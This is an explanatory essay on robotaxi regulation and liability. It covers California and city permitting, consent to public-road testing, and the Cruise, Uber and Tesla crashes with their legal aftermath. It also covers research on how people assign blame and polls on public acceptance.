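A company needs permission from two state agencies to run a robotaxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether it may test or deploy driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. Cities license ordinary taxis, but robotaxis are in the same legal category as limousines and ride-hailing, which the commission regulates statewide, so a city cannot block a robotaxi service by refusing it a licence.

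In summer 2023, Cruise and Waymo were seeking permission to run paid driverless services across all of San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. At the time, Cruise, then owned by General Motors, could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of the city. Waymo could charge only if a safety driver was on board.

San Francisco's transport agencies objected and wanted the state to expand the service in steps, collecting better data before each one. They complained mainly about cars that stopped in the wrong place. The fire department had recorded about 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its crews' way, including by driving into emergency scenes or blocking fire engines. Supporters also turned out, including disabled people who said the cars gave them independence that human drivers had denied them.

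On 10 August 2023, after postponing the decision and hearing hours of public comment, the commission voted three to one to approve both applications. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been a lawyer for Cruise. He acknowledged that there was not yet enough data to judge the cars against human drivers, but said he believed in their potential to make roads safer. By his account, the commission approved a promising experiment without having shown that its risk was acceptable. Within three months, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits after a serious crash.

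Three years later, each side can claim to have been partly right. The fire department had identified a real weakness, which the 2025 power cut exposed on a larger scale. But keeping Waymo's cars out could have led to up to about 80 more injury crashes in the city in 2024 alone, according to the estimate based on the company's own benchmark. A step-by-step expansion might have avoided some of the obstruction with fewer additional crashes than a ban, though nobody can say how many fewer.

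Attempts to give California's cities more power have mostly failed. A 2024 bill that would have let them issue their own permits did not pass. A law passed the same year, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, addresses the complaints more narrowly. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can send the company a notice, which the company must report to the DMV. Emergency officials can tell a company to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The law gives cities some control over where the cars go in an emergency, but cities still cannot decide whether the cars operate there.

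San Diego had no more choice than San Francisco. In August 2026, Waymo received its final approval to start service in San Diego, whether or not residents wanted it (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*).

San Francisco's leaders then turned to Congress. Traffic jams on the Fourth of July had added to the complaints from the power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Later that month Kevin Mullin, a congressman from nearby San Mateo, introduced a bill to set national procedures for robotaxis that meet emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). San Francisco's leaders supported the bill.

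### Places that refused or delayed

Local and state politicians have held robotaxis back, and not only because of the danger of crashes. In Minneapolis, where Waymo was already test-driving, some council members wanted an ordinance requiring a paid, licensed human monitor in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. They cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). The council passed the ordinance, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On 15 October 2026, FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported that the council had failed to override the veto.

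Requiring a human monitor in every car would have made the service pointless for the company, which saves money by not paying a driver. The rule is also doubtful as a safety measure, since people who only watch a machine drive seldom stay alert for long. It makes more sense as protection for drivers' jobs.

Boston has had a similar argument. In 2025, city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in each vehicle and studying the effects on workers and streets before any service began. In October 2026, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in the area, and several groups warned a transportation committee about economic harm as well as danger (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

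In New York, the obstacle to driverless cars is a state law that requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. New York City let Waymo test a handful of cars from August 2025 with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited paid services in the rest of the state, but dropped the plan in February 2026 because too few legislators supported it. Virginia also had no driverless cars in September 2026, and its legislators expected to take up the question in 2027 (Pope, 2026, *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet*).

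Washington, DC, is unusual because its council has many of the powers of a state legislature. Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a robotaxi bill in May 2026 and published a much-revised version in November. The revised bill would limit each company to 200 vehicles and the whole city to 800, and raising either limit would require a new law. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, calls it the most comprehensive city or state framework so far. Even if the council passes it this year, paid service is unlikely before 2028.

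Companies would first have to drive 75,000 miles in the city with nobody at the wheel. That distance is far too short to test crash safety, because by Waymo's benchmark across its cities, average human drivers would have about a 75% chance of covering it without an injury crash. But it may well be long enough to learn how the cars cope with Washington's motorcades, street closures and fire engines, which are the problems San Francisco complained about.

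Better crash figures would address only some of these objections. A driver who expects to lose her income to robotaxis would still have reason to oppose them even if they proved five times safer than she is.

### Should a city be able to say no?

The case for deciding at state or national level is partly practical. A robotaxi crosses city boundaries many times a day, and a company could hardly run one service under twenty sets of rules. Cities also have few engineers who can assess driving software. A council may also listen most to organised groups, such as taxi drivers, while the people whom safer cars would save do not know who they are and so cannot lobby.

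However, the city has to deal with the consequences when cars block its buses and ambulances, and its fire crews learned about the problem long before crash statistics could have shown it. A sensible division might leave the software to a national regulator and give cities binding powers to close streets, decide where cars can stop and obtain the data they need to manage their streets. Britain's rule goes further by giving the licensing authority a veto over the service. This protects residents better, but it can also shield the existing taxi trade from competition.

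Congress has considered moving the decision further away from cities. The SELF DRIVE Act would override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It would also add the "safety case" to American law. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, but the January draft would have companies certify their own, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The bill had sponsors from both parties but passed its subcommittee in February by only 12 votes to 11, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), and then stalled.

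A separate bill for trucks and other commercial vehicles, part of the BUILD America 250 Act, had much wider support. A House committee approved it in May by 62 to 2. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that makers would have to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one, and that existing limits on state truck safety laws would also apply to automated trucks. A human operator would have to be on board any vehicle carrying hazardous materials or mainly children. The act was still not law in mid-November, so American states remained free to allow, restrict or ban robotaxis.

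### Testing on people who never agreed

The pedestrian who crosses the robotaxi's route on her way to work may object that she is part of a test she was never asked to join, a more basic complaint than the city's. The company is still using what its cars encounter on public roads to improve its software.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, points out in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that self-driving cars "are not born smart". He treats a new technology as a social experiment in which it matters who learns what. His main example is the death of Joshua Brown in Florida in May 2016. Brown's Tesla was steering itself in Autopilot mode, a form of driver assistance, when it failed to detect a white truck crossing its path and hit the trailer at 74 miles per hour. The public heard of the crash only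 in late June, when Tesla published a blog post that described Autopilot as in a "public beta phase", meaning customers were using it while the company was still testing it.

Brown was an enthusiast who had chosen the car, but the truck driver and everyone else on that road had not. If a drug company tested an unfinished drug on passers-by, no ethics committee would accept as a justification that it might turn out to be better than the existing one. On this view, a good crash record does not excuse a company for starting without consent, because the company did not know the result in advance.

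Stilgoe worries more about what happens to the knowledge the test produces. He warns of a "privatization of learning", in which companies treat every failure as a reason to improve their own algorithms and resist outside rules. He contrasts this with aviation, where the industry's emphasis on learning from accidents together has made flying very safe, and argues for more data sharing. His complaint still applies, since robotaxi companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene, and Tesla withholds its crash descriptions.

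One reply is that human drivers also impose risks on people without their consent. Teenagers with learner's permits practise on the same streets and make beginner's mistakes without asking pedestrians for permission. People accept this because everyone has to learn somewhere and because a supervising adult sits beside the learner. Robotaxi companies similarly used safety drivers in their early tests. Even licensed drivers have usually had far less practice than Waymo's software.

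This reply is enough to reject the requirement that every person agree, which Taebi also rejects for collective projects. But the comparison with learners also counts against the companies in one respect. The state sets the learner's test, an examiner watches the learner drive, and other people know what the test involves. An American robotaxi company faces no comparable federal driving test, and much of what it learns remains its own property.

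Another reply is that elected bodies authorised the tests. California's legislature passed a law in 2012 that required the DMV to write rules for driverless cars, and Britain's Parliament passed the 2024 Act. People in a democracy are bound by many decisions they opposed, such as road rules. Authorisation by elected bodies therefore gives the permits a fair claim to normative legitimacy, whether or not residents believe the permits are legitimate.

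The strength of that claim depends on how much the elected body decided. Legislators in 2012 could not have known what a fleet of thousands would do in a power cut. Commissioners appointed by the governor made the important choice in San Francisco eleven years later, in August 2023, against the wishes of the city's elected leaders. Their authority came legally from the voters, but through a long chain. In the British Act, Parliament at least set the safety standard itself.

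Medicine offers a useful model for cases where individual consent is impossible. American researchers sometimes test emergency treatments on unconscious patients, who cannot consent. Federal rules allow this only if the treatment might benefit those patients. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand, disclose their plans and later their results to the public, and have an independent committee monitor the data. Waymo would meet some of these conditions. Pedestrians seem to benefit from its cars, San Francisco had a chance to object, and the company publishes its crash data. But no independent committee monitors that data and can recommend stopping the trial, and most other companies publish far less. By these standards, the lack of anyone who can review all the results on pedestrians' behalf is a bigger problem with testing on public roads than the lack of their consent.

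### What hearings, panels and elections have changed

Public hearings have had the most effect where the people holding them could still rewrite the rules. In Washington, DC, more than 80 people and organisations testified at a ten-hour hearing in July 2026. Among many changes, the bill that emerged in November gave ride-hailing drivers a right to organise, set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible robotaxis and removed the means by which officials could have raised the cap on vehicles.

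Companies also benefited from the revision. By Rogers's figures, the original bill would have charged an operator $6 million for an application and permit, while a company with the full 200 vehicles would now pay $165,000. If the transport department missed its deadline, the application would count as approved. The hearing alone does not explain these changes, since lobbying and private negotiation also took place, but they match concerns that workers, disabled riders and companies had all raised in public.

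The 2023 California hearing had no visible effect on the result. The commissioners were deciding on two applications under an existing programme, and approved them as the companies had asked. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports that residents spoke at a hearing on that city's ordinance in September. The council passed the ordinance, but one elected official was able to block it against the wishes of a majority of the others, and both sides could say they represented the voters.

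Hearings also favour people with time and strong feelings. A taxi driver whose job is at stake will wait hours to speak for two minutes, but a mildly worried pedestrian will not. Citizens' panels try to correct this by selecting ordinary residents, informing them and giving them time to discuss the issue. Stilgoe sees these discussions as a way for a society to learn about a technology while the technology can still be changed. The British government held workshops of this kind in 2018 and 2019, before it legislated. Participants could influence officials but had no vote on the law or on any permit.

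Elections have given people only imprecise control over the machine risks they face. In November 2026 the Democrats won control of the House of Representatives, and campaigners immediately petitioned the party to abandon the BUILD America 250 Act, partly because they feared it would put untested automated vehicles on the road. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transport committee, answered that there was no time to start from scratch, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). Most Democrats on the committee had already voted for the bill in May.

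## What happens after a serious crash, and who answers for it?

Cruise lost its California permits after a crash on 2 October 2023. The state had begun letting it charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour 53 days before the crash. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of one of Cruise's cars. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the street. She survived with severe injuries. Within 15 months of the crash, Cruise's majority owner, General Motors (GM), had given up on robotaxis.

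This crash is unusually well documented. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise's staff had told the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) submitted the findings to the state's utilities commission, with parts of the engineering analysis blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two accounts into one timeline.

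### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. The light changed and both set off. A woman then started across the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
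|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath | 0 |
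| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane. Its learned prediction model correctly forecast that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left the car less time to react when the Nissan hit her.

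The software also did not account for the possibility that the woman and the Nissan might collide, although the paths it had predicted for them were consistent with a collision. A camera on the Cruise car recorded the impact, but within a second the software had lost track of the woman, and after that it detected her only intermittently.

Exponent found that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Simple arithmetic supports this. To stop within 21.5 feet from 18.4 mph, a car has to slow by about 5 metres per second every second, or by about 7 if it takes a fifth of a second to begin, and both rates are ordinary for emergency braking. A person who needed half a second to react would have had to slow by about 14, which is more than tyres can manage. Cruise said its car "unavoidably struck her". This would be a fair defence of a human driver who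 reacted only when the pedestrian entered the lane, but robotaxi companies advertise faster reactions than a human's. An alert person might also have braked about two seconds earlier, on seeing the Nissan hit her.

The worst failure came after the car stopped. Its collision detector classified the crash as a side impact, so a twentieth of a second later the software began to pull the car over, as designed. The maneuver was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The car stopped again after 20 feet only because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

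Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced this design. A car that clears the lane quickly causes fewer traffic jams, but after it hits something it cannot identify, moving may do far more harm than blocking the road. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without looking.

### What Cruise told the authorities

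Hourly workers in a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, monitored Cruise's fleet around the clock, according to Fortune (2024). They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. One worker later described seeing her flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Even so, Cruise first classified the crash as a minor collision. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone at the company did.

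Cruise's managers were focused that night on correcting early news reports, which blamed the robotaxi alone and left out the Nissan. They had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan's role but ended before the dragging. A contractor at the scene had already found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car, but the managers apparently did not hear of it.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They chose not to correct the company's public statement, and staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her.

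Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. At a 10:30 a.m. meeting with NHTSA, the presenter's home internet connection kept failing, and the regulators never saw the full video clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although it appears as the "biggest issue" in notes from the preparatory meeting. An hour later Cruise met the DMV, whose officials later said the footage they saw had ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff present remembered playing all of it, and an examination of the presenter's computer did not settle the dispute. Only San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who met Cruise at 3:30 p.m., saw the whole video without interruption. They noticed the second movement immediately and asked about it.

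Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but the written crash report it filed an hour later left out the dragging, as did its follow-up report a week later. The DMV received the full video on 13 October, a week after Forbes, citing a local politician, reported the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. The law firm thought it implausible that a company would send one regulator a video it was hiding from another. Some evidence suggested otherwise, including second-hand accounts of an employee saying after the DMV meeting that they had "dodged a bullet". Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

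In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced a $500,000 fine in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* and agreed to defer prosecution for three years if the company kept to the terms. A company may accept such a deal to avoid a trial, and the charge concerned the written report rather than the meetings. Still, the admission is hard to square with the earlier conclusion of Quinn Emanuel, which had investigated for Cruise and said it could not establish intent.

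### Did the crash or the silence do more damage?

The woman's injuries came from the two collisions and the dragging, and fuller reports afterwards would not have reduced them. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million.

The government's financial penalties, by contrast, were all for poor disclosure, not for how the car drove. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and put it under closer oversight for at least two years. California's utilities commission settled with Cruise for $112,500 over what the company had told the commission. With the criminal fine, the penalties total about $2.1 million.

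It is harder to say how much of the loss of the permits was due to the cars' safety and how much to what the company failed to disclose. When the DMV suspended the permits on 24 October, it said that Cruise's cars might not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. It also said that the company had failed to disclose the pullover, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

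Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down mainly because of its poor communication, rather than the crash itself. The timing partly supports him. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices the morning after the crash to discuss expanding the fleet. The department left Cruise's permits in place for three weeks, and suspended them after its officials had accused the company of misleading them. The software fault was also repairable. In early November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said it had an update that would have kept the car still.

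But the fault existed across the fleet, and Cruise's leaders had rejected their engineers' proposal to consider grounding the cars until they had a fix. The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". A regulator with all the facts on the first morning would have had good reason to stop the cars at once. Prompt disclosure might therefore have led to an earlier but shorter suspension, since the DMV could have lifted it once the software was fixed. Some employees would probably also have kept their jobs. Eleven who were involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff.

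GM's withdrawal had other causes too. GM (2024) said in December that it would stop funding robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition, and did not mention the crash. It expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. According to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*, GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* links the decision to the collision and the suspension. The lost year surely made a costly project look worse, but Cruise was losing money heavily before the crash.

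### The death of Elaine Herzberg

An earlier case shows that a crash can end a test programme even if the company hides nothing from investigators. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an automated test car.

The car was driving itself with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The NTSB found that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the label changed, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking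 for a second, a delay meant to prevent needless hard stops. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Vasquez had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

Within days, police released video from the car, and Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. But Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the company never resumed them there. In 2019 the NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber's weak safety management, the state's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk had contributed to the crash.

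Uber's software failed to identify a person who was in plain view of its sensors for more than five seconds, and she died. The crash alone was enough to stop the tests, with no dispute over what the company had disclosed. Koopman's explanation for Cruise's collapse therefore does not apply to all serious crashes.

### Waymo's serious cases

Waymo has had no comparable case in which its own software clearly caused a serious injury. The closest test of its openness came on 23 January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph and the child had minor injuries. The company contacted NHTSA the same day and described the crash publicly. The agency opened an investigation, and the service continued. Waymo's prompt disclosure does not settle whether a careful driver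 would have been going slower outside a school at drop-off time.

In several of the worst crashes that summer, another vehicle caused the first harm. In Los Angeles on 26 July, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* compares the accounts. Waymo told NHTSA that the pedestrian was seriously injured and that two of its riders alleged injuries, while police said four people besides the pedestrian were treated at the scene. In Miami Beach the same month, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and pushed the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to the company's report, which The Machine Record reproduces. The public version of the report omits the exact date and the street names.

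The Dallas death most resembles the start of the Cruise crash. Police said a car hit a man on Maple Avenue late on Friday, 7 August 2026, and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) identifies the first vehicle as an SUV. This was at least the third fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo.

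The police account gives the cause of the first impact, but it cannot show how well the robotaxi performed. The morning after the San Francisco crash, a police official told Cruise that its part had been "secondary or incidental", which reasonably described the first collision but left out the dragging. To compare Dallas properly with San Francisco, investigators need the Waymo's speed, when it began to brake, and video that runs until its final stop.

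### Vallejo and the driver behind the wheel

Early on 22 October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was trying to cross Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old driver said the car had been in "Full Self-Driving" mode. Despite its name, this mode is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla tells drivers they must stay in control.

According to the highway patrol's review of the car's video, reported in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026), the Tesla was travelling at 70 mph. It braked and steered left before its right front corner hit an elderly man, and at least one other vehicle then hit him. Only the Tesla's driver stayed at the scene. Officers did not cite the driver there, but prosecutors could still charge him if the investigation finds him responsible.

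Video of the road does not show whether the driver or the software braked, but the car's computer may have recorded this and whether the system was on. At 70 mph, even hard braking takes about 70 metres, so perhaps neither the driver nor the software could have avoided hitting a man crossing a dark motorway. The legal position is simpler than the facts, because the driver had a duty to supervise. If the car had been a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, investigators would have started with the company.

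### Who has answered in court

Vasquez is the only person convicted over Herzberg's death. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In 2019, a prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family.

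Civil juries can divide responsibility more finely. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides and badly injured Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had his foot on the accelerator while he reached for a phone he had dropped. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. Lawyers for Angulo and Benavides's family argued that Tesla had oversold the system and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

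In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it could not find some of the crash data, but an expert for the victims' side recovered it from the car's computer.

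Other cases have gone better for Tesla. Barmann notes that in 2026 it quietly settled with the family of a 71-year-old woman killed in Arizona in 2023 by a Tesla using Full Self-Driving. A settlement compensates the family without a public ruling on fault. In October 2026 a federal court also blocked a class action over Tesla's claim that its cars have the hardware for full self-driving, largely because of where the claim appeared on its website. That ruling concerned marketing to buyers and does not protect Tesla from claims by people its cars injure.

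### Britain's answer

These American cases took years and depended on proving who had been careless or what was wrong with the car. British law is meant to spare victims from having to prove either. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

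Suppose the San Francisco crash had happened in London, with an approved car. The woman could have claimed from the robotaxi's insurer for the injuries it caused, without proving that the collision detector was defective. A court might have reduced the payment because she crossed against the signal. The insurer and the company would then have argued between themselves over the software.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with criminal responsibility. It requires a company to answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. While a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but must take over when the car issues a valid request and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A service with nobody in that seat needs a licensed operator.

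The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. Under a law like this, Cruise's incomplete report could have exposed individual managers to prison. But most of the Act is not yet in force, and no court has tested it. It would also change little for the driver in Vallejo, because driver assistance does not count as self-driving.

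### Blaming the nearest human

The Tempe case fits a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described. She argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the human operator closest to it, even one who had little control. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but protects the technology and the company that built it rather than the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

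Vasquez fits this only partly. She failed in her duty to watch the road because she was looking at a phone. But Uber, which had earlier put two people in each car, had left one person with the dull job of watching a machine that was nearly always right, and the NTSB criticised its lack of measures against complacency. Vasquez was convicted but nobody who designed this arrangement was, even though it was foreseeable that some safety driver would stop paying attention.

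Cruise had nobody in the car, but the blame could similarly have fallen on the paralegal who wrote the first incomplete crash report. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's lawyers had provided little oversight, and Koopman points out that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved the text. Quinn Emanuel put most of the blame on senior leaders rather than on the paralegal, and the chief executive resigned.

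### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The main driver steered and a backup driver could step in, and the researchers varied which was a human and which was a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver intervened wrongly, so only the backup driver made a mistake. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to intervene, so both made mistakes.

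When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty software in cars with shared control, and that national safety rules might be needed instead. The Benavides jury assigned the human twice as much responsibility as Tesla, which fits these findings, but its award of $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla was not lenient.

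Other experiments have found the opposite bias. In four experiments published in 2022, with 1,045 participants in total, Peng Liu and Yong Du compared reactions to equivalent crashes caused by either the human or the automation in a car with shared control. People judged the crash more harshly when the automation had caused it. They also blamed the system and its makers more, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. In two studies from 2021, Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same mistake, even in situations they considered difficult.

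The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Awad's main result concerns how people divide blame between a human and a machine that both failed in the same crash. Liu and Franklin compared crashes caused by a human with crashes caused by a machine. Someone could easily judge a machine that fails alone more harshly than a human who does, and still think that a human supervisor should have stepped in. But this does not explain the whole conflict, because Awad's participants were no harsher on the machine when it alone had made a mistake.

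People may even blame a robotaxi that did nothing wrong. In three experiments published in 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues described crashes that another vehicle had caused. Participants held the maker of the blameless car more liable if the car was automated, apparently because the automated car drew their attention and they imagined ways it could have avoided the crash. Cruise's managers feared this reaction on the night of 2 October, and they had some reason to. But imagining how the car could have avoided a crash is also useful to a safety engineer, because the Cruise car could in fact have avoided the second collision.

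Mads Arnestad and colleagues (2024) found that people blamed the occupant of a self-driving car more if the car had a manual mode, even when the occupant had no time to use it. This supports Elish's argument, and suggests that keeping a steering wheel in a driverless car to reassure passengers could lead people to blame them for a crash.

In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff of a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who might have to work in such vehicles. They told participants that the crew would not have to touch the wheel or pedals, and asked who would be most responsible if an autonomous ambulance crashed. For an ordinary journey, 21 chose the crew on board, 8 the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 the fire department. For an emergency run, the crew was still the most common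 answer, chosen by 19.

The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average. They trusted the ambulance less on emergency runs, but their views on blame hardly changed, so trust and blame seem to depend on different things. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that professional duty may explain the answers. A firefighter who expects to answer for everything that happens in the ambulance may feel responsible for what the software does too.

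This was a small survey at one station, and it asked about an imaginary vehicle. It had no comparison group with a human driver, so it cannot show whether automation shifted blame. But it suggests that people can accept blame for a machine they do not control, as well as assign it to others. One participant, however, wrote that they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be responsible for a crash during it.

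## Does living with driverless cars make people accept them?

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. It found that 5% had ridden in a driverless car and 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. But 40% of those who had taken a ride were very or extremely comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who had not.

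Robotaxi companies could take this gap as a sign that resistance will fade as more people try the cars. But the gap could also exist because people who already feel comfortable are more likely to order a ride.

### Does a ride change minds?

Even if riding changes nobody's mind, the whole gap could arise because people who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to ride in them. Very comfortable people who have ridden make up 2% of all adults (40% of 5%), and equally comfortable people who have never ridden make up a little under 5%. If riding had no effect, then about 30% of people who were already very comfortable took a ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. That ninefold difference is plausible, since someone who dreads driverless cars has little reason to get into one.

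Riders also differ from non-riders in where they live, because few American cities had robotaxis at the time. Some riders may have been thinking of a trip in a Tesla with driver assistance. Pew surveyed everyone only once, so its figures cannot show whether people felt comfortable before they rode or only afterward.

A better test is to question the same people before and after a ride. In a field experiment that Zhigang Xu, Peng Liu and colleagues published in 2018, 300 students rode in an automated test car and trusted the technology more afterwards. This fits the anecdotes of nervous passengers who soon relaxed. But students who have just had a smooth ride may feel differently a month later, or after a ride that goes badly. A robotaxi company could cheaply run a more convincing study by offering free rides to a random half of a group of residents and questioning both halves some months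 later.

Even if riding in a driverless car reassures passengers, it may do little to reassure people outside the car. A passenger on a comfortable ride learns how the car brakes and turns, but learns little about whether it will stop for someone on a crossing. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 American citizens, 61% said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, and 62% as a pedestrian in a city that had them. Only 26% would feel unsafe walking in a city without them.

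### Opinion as robotaxis spread

American opinion has become somewhat warmer as the services have grown. In March 2025, 26% of respondents to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. The share was 25% in YouGov's second *Driverless Cars* poll of 2025, in September, and 32% in May 2026. Several other answers changed over the same eight months:

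| Share of American respondents | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about driverless cars | 25% | 32% |
| Support driverless taxis in their own city or town | 24% | 31% |
| Oppose them there | 58% | 51% |
| Expect widespread use to increase deaths and injuries | 42% | 34% |
| Think a driverless car is safer to ride in than an average person's car | 7% | 7% |
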